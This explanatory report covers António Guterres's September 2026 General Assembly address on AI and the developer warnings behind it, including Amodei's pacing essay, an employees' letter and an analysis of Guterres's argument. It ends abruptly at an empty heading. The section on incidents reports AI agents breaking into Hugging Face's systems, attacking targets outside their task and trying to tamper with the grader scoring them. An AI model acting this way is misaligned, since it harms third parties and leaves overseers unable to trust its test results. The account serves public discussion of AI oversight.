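# AI developers' own warnings in Guterres's 2026 General Assembly address

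## What Guterres said in September 2026

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave his last address to the General Assembly's general debate on 22 September 2026. National leaders speak at the debate in New York each year, and the Secretary-General opens it with a report on the state of the world. Artificial intelligence was one of the four main subjects of the 2026 address. Guterres said that the people who build AI systems were now raising the alarm about them. He asked for common safeguards, a pace of development that the safeguards could match, and an international arrangement to manage the risks.

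Press reports cover Guterres's remark about developers in a single sentence. Radio Santa Fe's *Asamblea de la ONU* (2026), a Colombian broadcaster's report, gives it in Spanish: «Los propios desarrolladores que crean estos sistemas están dando ahora la voz de alarma». In English, this means that the very developers who create these systems are now raising the alarm. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), an Associated Press story, paraphrases the line similarly.

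Governments had heard warnings about AI from academics and campaigners for years, and Guterres was drawing attention to the warnings now coming from its developers. Developers' alarm, meaning public warnings of grave danger from AI by the companies, executives and researchers who build it, gets much of its force from the fact that builders see their systems before anyone else does and make their living from them. Guterres had used this argument in 2023, but in September 2026 he had new material to support it. The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026) linked his remarks that month to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown.

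### A speaker who can only persuade

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer, who runs its staff and carries out the tasks that member states give him. He cannot pass laws, impose sanctions or give orders to states or companies. Article 99 of the Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, but the Council decides what to do about it. He can also mediate, publish reports and make speeches. A president who warns about AI can follow the warning with a bill, but giving the speech was most of what Guterres could do.

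Guterres was addressing the General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. But it can create new bodies, and it has created two for AI.

The Security Council is much smaller and much stronger. Its 15 members can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, including sanctions and the use of force. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a decision, which gives them what AP's *‘Your power isn’t so super’* (2026) calls "inordinate sway". The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are mostly American and Chinese. Because both countries have a veto, the Council could not bind either of them on AI against its will.

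Guterres also had little political backing and little time left, as his second five-year term was to end on 31 December. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, described a decade in which major powers increasingly bypassed the UN and Washington slashed its funding. Nearly 130 leaders came to New York for the debate, but China's president, Xi Jinping, and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa did not. Donald Trump attended, and later the same day he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

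### The AI passage of the address

Guterres built the address around power. ABC News lists his "four great tests": power over war and peace, the power that feeds climate chaos, the power that AI unleashes, and the power that concentrates wealth. Early in the speech, before he reached the AI test, he described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few private corporations and individuals. *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines* (Louis, 2026) reports that he then added a second transfer, from humans to machines, and gave autonomous weapons and AI agents "going rogue" as examples. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and one that goes rogue acts outside its instructions. In the extreme case, which specialists call loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

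Guterres began the passage on AI with the same theme. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports his argument that territory, industry and finance used to decide who held power, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do. He said this new power is in few hands and is growing faster than anyone's ability to understand its consequences. He also recalled warning the Assembly about AI almost a decade earlier. That warning came in 2017, in his first address as Secretary-General.

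Guterres then delivered the line that most reporters quoted: "The danger is not technology. The danger is technology without accountability." By this he meant capability that nobody oversees and decisions that nobody can see into. His remark about developers came around this point. In Moyo's account, he said that the risks were getting harder to ignore as capabilities grew, even among the companies developing the technology.

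The address relies on AI developers for the claim that something is wrong, but its diagnosis of missing accountability covers only part of what worried them. The diagnosis suits an audience of governments, which know how to impose accountability through disclosure rules, inspectors and liability in court. But a company could be entirely open with its regulator and still lose control of a system that neither of them understood. When Guterres described the developers' worry more fully, at a press conference six days earlier, he said that development was outrunning the understanding of the risks. Oversight can force a company to admit to that gap in knowledge, and perhaps to wait until it has closed it, but does not itself close the gap.

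He then turned from the developers to the duty of states, especially those with the greatest AI capabilities. Radio Santa Fe took this as a clear reference to the United States and China. He asked these countries to share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards. The first two requests are modest, because rivals can warn each other about a dangerous fault and still compete, as airlines do when they exchange accident findings.

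Guterres cited the Cold War to show that rivals can do this. He said the nuclear powers had set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstanding, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe, and that AI needed "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". The history supports him up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and from 1972 they signed agreements that limited their missiles. Each still regarded the other as its chief enemy, so distrust alone is a poor reason to do nothing.

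The comparison is weaker in practice. Both superpowers owned their warheads, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Private companies own most frontier AI, as Guterres had just complained, and satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what the computers inside are training. A government that signed an AI agreement would be making promises about firms it does not run, and its rival would have trouble checking that the firms complied.

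Guterres then made his two main proposals to governments, as quoted by Slodkowski. He said leaders should "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", with the extra safeguards that the risks call for, and "work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework" with independent oversight. Responsible pacing is his phrase for matching the speed of AI development to the safeguards available. Under the framework, many states would manage AI's risks together, and someone other than the companies would check the results.

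Guterres's wording is cautious. Advancing the conditions for pacing stops short of pacing development, and working towards a framework can take a very long time. News accounts of the speech mention no threshold at which development should slow, no deadline, and no oversight body. A Secretary-General has reasons to speak this way, because he cannot order anyone to act and a specific plan gives each government something specific to refuse. However, this wording also means a government could endorse both phrases without changing anything.

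Guterres said the place to start was the UN's own mechanisms. He mentioned the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on common principles for AI governance, and the two bodies the Assembly has since created. He also asked that developing countries share in AI's benefits, and said it must be shaped "by humanity, with humanity and for all humanity".

Guterres ended the passage with two points on which he thought agreement should be easy. The first was that companies should not test unregulated systems on children. The second was that no machine should make life-and-death decisions. For him, this rules out autonomous weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said. Neither point depends on the developers' warnings, so someone who thought the talk of losing control was overblown could accept both. That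 may be why he kept them for the end.

### The press conference of 16 September

Guterres made the argument at greater length on 16 September, when he met reporters ahead of the Assembly's week of leaders. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News story, records that he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported his words alongside Trump's recent remarks and growing calls from AI companies for a slower pace.

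Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that development was outpacing our understanding of the risks. Some of them wanted a pause, and many wanted guardrails. He said the world could not afford to ignore such concerns, especially when they came from "those on the frontlines of the development of AI". Governments therefore had to take up their responsibilities, the first of which is to protect their citizens, including from threats posed by AI. National action would not be enough, because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. Voluntary pauses would not solve the problem either if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

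The developers' warnings support one premise of the argument, that AI poses a danger serious enough to act on. This is the premise a sceptical government would dispute, whereas hardly any government would deny that it has a duty to protect its citizens. The step about borders does not depend on anyone's testimony. It follows from how AI spreads, since a system trained in one country can be in use in most others within days.

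In the last step of his argument, Guterres disagrees with some of the developers he cites. He accepts their warnings of danger but does not want to leave the remedy to them. Each of his three adjectives corresponds to a way a voluntary pause can fail. If one company pauses alone, its rivals continue, and a less cautious firm creates the danger anyway. If nobody outside the company can verify the pause, competitors have no reason to believe in it and so no reason to join. If the pause covers only some firms or countries, the work moves to the others. Companies cannot easily fix these problems among themselves. Governments might, with inspections and rules that cover everyone, so the weakness of voluntary pauses is another reason for governments to act.

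He did not call for a pause himself, but said that if people thought development ought to slow once the dangers grew too large, then "we need more than good intentions". He directly asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems would need stronger safeguards or other measures. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) led with his appeal to competitors to avoid "a race to the bottom on AI safety". "Responsible pacing", the phrase he brought to the Assembly six days later, seems to express the same conditional idea in diplomatic terms. It allows for a slowdown without asking for one, so a government that would reject the word "pause" outright can at least discuss it.

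On 16 September, Guterres spoke of "a growing number" of those building AI and noted that they disagreed about the remedy. In the Spanish wording of his 22 September address, he referred simply to the developers themselves. The earlier version was more accurate. The Indian Awaaz reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had said in the preceding days that development needed to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had distanced his company from that position. Someone who heard only the address could have thought that the whole industry agreed.

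### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Besides companies, Guterres could also draw on evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for all UN member states. Its sister body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and others, and neither body can make rules.

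Both bodies took about three years to set up. Guterres's advisory body on AI was at work by 2023 and recommended them in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact that September, and the Assembly established both bodies by resolution in August 2025 (Kashmir Life, *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*). A month later the Assembly held a meeting in New York to launch the Dialogue, where its president, Annalena Baerbock, said that changes which once took centuries and decades now happen in months (Baerbock (2025), *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Three years is quick for the UN but slow compared with frontier AI, where several generations of models can come and go in that time, and this gap was a large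 part of Guterres's complaint.

The Panel had already warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of malicious users, according to the timeline in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. It added that the technology was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Shortly before the general debate, it issued a thematic brief on AI safety and the risk that humans lose control, which Moyo mentions alongside the address.

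Guterres used both the developers' warnings and the Panel's June warning in the address. The Panel's warning was much the same as the developers', but it came from people whom the member states had asked to look into the matter. A government that suspects AI companies of exaggerating can set their statements aside, but it still has to answer the Panel. The Panel's support is not completely independent, since outside experts learn much of what they know about frontier systems from what the companies publish, but it is a firmer basis than an executive's word.

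### His other speeches on AI in 2026

Guterres talked about AI all year, but mostly gave reasons for governing it other than developers' own warnings. On 15 January he presented his priorities for 2026 to the General Assembly, noting that it was the last time he would present his annual priorities there (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*). UN News (2026) reported that he deplored the growing concentration of wealth and power and warned against leaving algorithms under the control of a handful of companies. In February he spoke to the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of states that work together on the digital economy. He reminded members of their agreement that humanity should steer technology and not the reverse, according to JURIST's *UN secretary general discusses future of AI accountability* (2026). These reports present AI companies as holding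 too much power and do not cite the companies' own warnings about AI.

Guterres's speech opening the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July came closer, though much of it was hopeful. In the official UN text, he said that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most and electricity took a century, whereas AI could "compress decades of development into years". He asked governments to choose between "governing by design" and "drifting by default". But he also said that companies were putting AI into use faster than even "the people building it" could keep up with. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an experiment is being run on our own societies". To vibe-code is to describe a program to an AI and accept whatever code comes back, and he feared that societies were treating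 their future in roughly the same way.

In his July speech in Geneva, Guterres cited the builders' inability to keep up as evidence that AI was moving too fast. In September he relayed what they were telling the public themselves. A skeptic can contest a Secretary-General's opinion that engineers have lost control of the pace of their own work, but the point is harder to dismiss when the heads of their companies make it.

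On 17 July he returned to fairness between countries. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he insisted that all of humanity must shape AI, and that the next phase should turn commitments into practical support for countries that have little of it.

In September, Guterres changed the emphasis of an argument that was at least three years old, most likely because of the AI companies. He now presented the developers' own warnings as a reason for governments to act. He had already complained in Geneva about the speed of development, but now he wanted governments to manage it. Both changes since July came within days of public calls for a slowdown by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

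On 24 November, Guterres repeated his proposals in slightly more detail at a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. He said states would have to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, and the safeguards those risks require. To support the request, he cited dangers that the Council's diplomats already deal with, including AI that helps choose targets in war, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and falsehoods that leave the parties to a conflict unable to agree on what is real.

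Guterres also spoke about the companies in November, telling the Council, "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable." He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that the makers of AI should meet the same standard.

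## The company warnings behind the speech

Guterres spoke ten days after the heads of three American AI companies backed slower development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it the same day. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. The companies had also begun to disclose incidents in which their AI agents did things nobody had asked for.

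### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei had already warned in a 38-page essay in January 2026 that superhuman AI posed a "real danger" of damage to civilisation itself unless people intervened quickly and intelligently, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In another essay that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moved too slowly, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he also thought AI companies were moving too fast.

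He explained why in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It begins with his hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His company had long tried to build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would compete on safety too. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that this was not enough, and he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

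One reason was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which specialists call recursive self-improvement. Each generation of AI helps build a better one, which does the same job faster, so the people in charge have less and less time to study one system before the next arrives. Amodei thought that the process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

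His other reason was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about how much harm a more capable group would do if it behaved equally badly. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

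This forecast assumes that agents will become far more capable in that time without becoming much better behaved. The growth in capability fits the trend he describes. It is less certain that behavior won't improve much, because the July incident gave OpenAI and its rivals a strong reason to find and fix the fault. Amodei argues for slowing down because the fixes may take longer than the next jump in capability. His six months run until March 2027, so nobody could yet say in early December 2026 whether he was right.

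Amodei distinguishes his remedy, which he calls pacing, from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, so it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

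Anthropic immediately committed to one part of Amodei's plan, the use of what he calls embedded evaluators. These are outside specialists from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees, check whether it kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. The right to publish may be the most valuable of these, since other companies and governments learn nothing from an evaluator who can report only to management.

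The rest of the plan depends on other companies and on governments. Amodei wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch its work but did not promise to slow down on its own. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that the company had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

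He asked governments to require the other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too. He also asked Washington for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, so that rival companies could talk about safety. Governments would only have to permit these talks, not take part. Berkowitz quotes two more requests, made the same day by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy. She wanted the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China", and she wanted a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the authorities stop unsafe ones.

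It is hard to cut China off from chips and negotiate a joint slowdown with it at the same time. Anthropic could answer that a longer American lead would give American companies more room to slow down, and that a China with fewer chips would have more reason to negotiate. Guterres's requests for shared information and joint testing do not create this conflict.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Altman had moved towards a similar position before the essay came out. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story of 11 September, reports that he told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. He said this amid growing concern about more capable systems and about recent incidents in which models had escaped human control.

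Altman replied to Amodei on X on 12 September, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Constantin puts this reply a day after the essay, but the same article dates the essay to Saturday and was itself published that evening, so both date from 12 September. Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea, promised that OpenAI would have them too, and said pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside the company in recent weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported two days later that he expected the shift towards safety to have a downside, but thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly.

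These statements contain much less than Amodei's essay. In the quoted remarks, Altman described no particular disaster, gave no date for one and asked governments for nothing. The reports mention that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories, but they give no condition for doing so. However, Berkowitz recalls that in August OpenAI had already announced a unilateral slowdown in developing its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic, by comparison, was offering access to evaluators.

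Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right". He gave no evidence and made no commitment. His company competes with Anthropic but also leases a large amount of data-centre capacity to it, so he had business reasons both to welcome a slowdown at Anthropic and to stay on good terms with it.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed the call, though more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel, a longtime developer of artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability), gives a hostile account of the essay.

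### The incidents

OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. That is about one action every 25 seconds, which helps explain why human supervisors find such agents hard to follow. OpenAI's own account and an investigation METR published on 26 August document the incident.

Amodei drew on METR's investigation when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to break into the grader, the software that scored their performance. This matters for oversight because companies rely on test scores when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and those scores are less reliable if the model tampers with them.

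The companies also disclosed an incident in May involving RubyGems, the public service from which Ruby programmers download shared code. Hugging Face is a similar service for people who build AI. Thousands of other organisations depend on material from these two services, so trouble at either one can spread widely.

Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that similar but less severe incidents than the one at Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at his company. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This was generous towards a competitor, and it also helped his argument, because a fault shared by all the companies is a better reason for all of them to slow down than a fault that one company needs to fix in its own product.

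None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, and the developers did not claim otherwise. But the incidents are evidence that agents already act against their makers' wishes, sometimes together and for days at a time. How bad this would be with more capable agents is a matter of judgement.

### The employees' statement and a resignation

The largest group of developers to warn about AI signed an open letter in the same month as the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it. The number later rose to 1,171.

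The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is only a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities then accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that society might need the option to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for doing so.

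ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a request to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. The signatories had made the more modest request that governments be able to slow AI down, and they left open whether and when anyone should do it. Even a person who was fairly relaxed about the present danger could sign, which probably helped the letter attract so many names. Its 1,171 signatories therefore did not necessarily all want a slowdown.

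Some signatories sounded more alarmed in the comments they added. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards the point where AI's ability to improve AI runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what AI systems can do, found the recent pace a shock. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed to her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

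The signatories were a tiny share of the companies' combined workforce, since Google and Meta alone employ well over 100,000 people, most of whom do not build frontier AI. But many signatories were senior. The first 20 names on the list include people who direct the research they described as a possible danger: Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

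Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a much harsher message. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing. Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) quotes his statement that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives". According to Goertzel, Coxon also said that people who build AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders cannot check what Coxon's colleagues told him in private, but his resignation helped make AI safety front-page news in the week before Amodei's essay. Berkowitz thought the essay would work as a reply to the resignation even if Amodei had not intended it as one.

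### How widely developers shared the alarm

Among the leading American developers, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown with few reservations, and the head of Google DeepMind supported it with more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea. But Meta's staff were divided. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, had signed the July statement and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". A chief executive's position for or against a slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what the people building the systems think.

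The first 20 signatories listed all work for American companies or their subsidiaries. No Chinese company joined the September calls. This is a serious gap in an argument addressed to the whole General Assembly, because Chinese developers make some of the world's strongest models, and their government might take a warning from them more seriously than one from Anthropic, which wants to stop China from buying advanced chips.

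Some people in the industry rejected the call outright. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to end open source, the practice of releasing AI models for anyone to download and change, and to concentrate power in Anthropic. The objection has some basis. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so rules that let the authorities block or withdraw unsafe models would burden open-source developers most. But the objection is about who would gain from such rules, and it leaves open whether the Hugging Face agents were a sign of worse to come.

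Goertzel went further, calling the proposal "dubious" and arguing, as his title suggests, that Amodei had designed a slowdown that would never happen. He also rejected the belief behind much of the alarm, calling the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect". So people disagreed about the danger as well as the remedy, including some who had spent their careers trying to build such systems.

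Dave Karpf, an outside critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. Guterres had made a similar point the day before, telling reporters that voluntary pauses would not be enough.

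| Warning | Date in 2026 | Evidence offered | Request to governments | Company's own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | Companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | None, as the signatories could not bind their employers |
| OpenAI on its model Astra | August | Cybersecurity concerns about the model | None reported | Slower development of Astra |
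| Amodei's essay, with Heck's post | 12 September | Faster progress since the summer; the Hugging Face incident | Compulsory evaluators, an antitrust waiver, a testing law, chip controls and talks with other governments | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Altman's post | 12 September | None reported | None reported | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Musk's post | 12 September | None | None | None |

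Only two of the five warnings came with requests to governments, although Guterres used the developers' alarm as a reason for governments to act. Amodei, Heck and the employees asked for government action most clearly, and they mainly addressed Washington.

### Which warnings Guterres had in mind

In the press reports of the address, Guterres names no company, executive or document. The connection between his remarks and Amodei's proposal comes from The Indian Awaaz. Any link between his words and a particular warning is therefore inferred from wording and dates.

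Two texts closely match Guterres's wording. At his press conference on 16 September, he spoke of development outpacing our understanding of the risks. The employees had written in July of systems beyond their ability to understand or control, and Amodei used nearly the same words on 12 September. Guterres's phrase "responsible pacing" also suggests a connection, because both texts have "pacing" in their titles. So does his complaint that voluntary pauses were "unverifiable", because Amodei had just proposed embedded evaluators as the way to verify promises about pacing.

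This makes it likely that Guterres or his speechwriters knew the July statement, the September essay or the news coverage of them, but the speech may have had other sources. By 2026 many people were saying that AI was advancing faster than people could understand it, and the UN's own Scientific Panel had said so in June. Guterres himself had already said in Geneva on 6 July, three weeks before the employees published their statement, that even the people building AI could not keep up with it.

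Guterres's words may also cover Altman, Musk and Coxon, since he spoke of companies and developers in the plural and OpenAI was by then the obvious second company. When he told the Assembly about AI agents "going rogue", he may well have been thinking of the Hugging Face incident, the best-known example at the time. Both are reasonable guesses. Slodkowski's report of the address mentions the executives who were to brief the Security Council the next day. It is also reasonable to guess that Guterres's words cover them, since he probably knew what they had been saying in public.

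Guterres told reporters on 16 September that some of the people building AI wanted a pause, which does not match what any of the chief executives had said. Amodei had expressly said that pacing did not mean halting, and Altman had also talked about pacing. Guterres may have been thinking of individual researchers or of OpenAI's decision on Astra, or he may have used "pause" loosely. The difference matters to governments, which would need a rule for when work may restart if they chose a pause, or for how fast it may go if they chose pacing.

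Nothing in the reported wording of the address or the press conference suggests that Guterres was thinking specifically of Amodei's January essay, the RubyGems incident or Anthropic's four cases.

### What the companies did about their own warnings

On 18 September, six days after the essay and four days before the address, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Their central claim, the Associated Press reported that month, was that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

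American antitrust law lets a company slow its own work for almost any reason, but it forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less for their money. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies agreed, and courts have long held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to prove this. An essay and a few posts supporting it are weak evidence of an agreement. Still, Altman publicly promised to match what Anthropic had just done, which is the kind of exchange that worries company lawyers.

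Amodei had wanted his waiver to solve this problem, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the question. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A US waiver would not have settled the matter abroad. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that the only comparable protection it has since written for standards agreements between competitors covers sustainability.

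The suit also gives some support to Guterres's criticism of voluntary pauses. Companies that openly coordinate a slowdown risk being sued by people like these subscribers. If they avoid coordinating for that reason, each has to slow down alone, and a pause becomes "isolated", as he put it. A government can remove this difficulty by ordering all of them to slow down, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring.

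On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

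These were the first steps in which Anthropic accepted a delay without waiting for its competitors, which it had not offered to do in September. Amodei's requests to governments had also become more specific. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei still asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

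The six-week delay itself probably made very little difference to the danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors had not stopped their own training. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, which nobody can measure directly, and it leaves out any effect of Anthropic's example on other companies or governments.

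Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think the United States could not do it alone. They would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

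## Whether developers' alarm is a good reason for governments to act

Guterres did not set out his argument step by step. His remarks in September 2026, together with one assumption he left unspoken, come to six premises:

1. The people who build frontier AI say that it could do grave harm.
2. They know these systems better than outsiders do.
3. Saying so runs against their own interest, which makes them credible.
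4. They say that they cannot manage the danger alone.
5. Governments must protect their citizens from dangers of this kind.
6. The danger crosses borders, so governments must act together.

Premises 1 to 3 support the belief that the danger is real. Premise 4 explains why the companies need help, and premises 5 and 6 explain why governments should address the danger together. Premise 3 is the unspoken assumption. At the press conference that Xinhua reported, Guterres said governments should listen to developers because developers work on the front lines. That is a reason to think developers are knowledgeable, but knowledgeable people can still be dishonest, as tobacco companies were about cigarettes. Many listeners trust a warning from an AI company because giving one seems bad for business.

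At most, the argument gives a government that has not seen the evidence a reason to raise its estimate of how likely AI is to be dangerous. How much it should raise that estimate depends mainly on premise 3.

### What the builders know

Premise 1 is true if it means that many builders give such warnings, but not if it means that all of them do, since Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the September calls.

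Premise 2 is largely true of the systems themselves. A company can study a model for months before release, test it without its safety filters, and read the full record of what its agents did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had to wait until late August for METR's investigation.

Developers know much less about what happens after a system leaves the company. Amodei's account of what AI agents did in July is therefore more reliable than his view of the damage a botnet could do by March 2027, which depends on how well banks, hospitals and network operators defend themselves.

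Some developers also say that they do not understand their own systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Such an admission is expert information, just as it is when a doctor says that nobody can yet treat a disease. It would be foolish to ignore the doctor for not having a cure. If the people who know a system best cannot predict what it will do, probably nobody else can.

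### Testimony against interest

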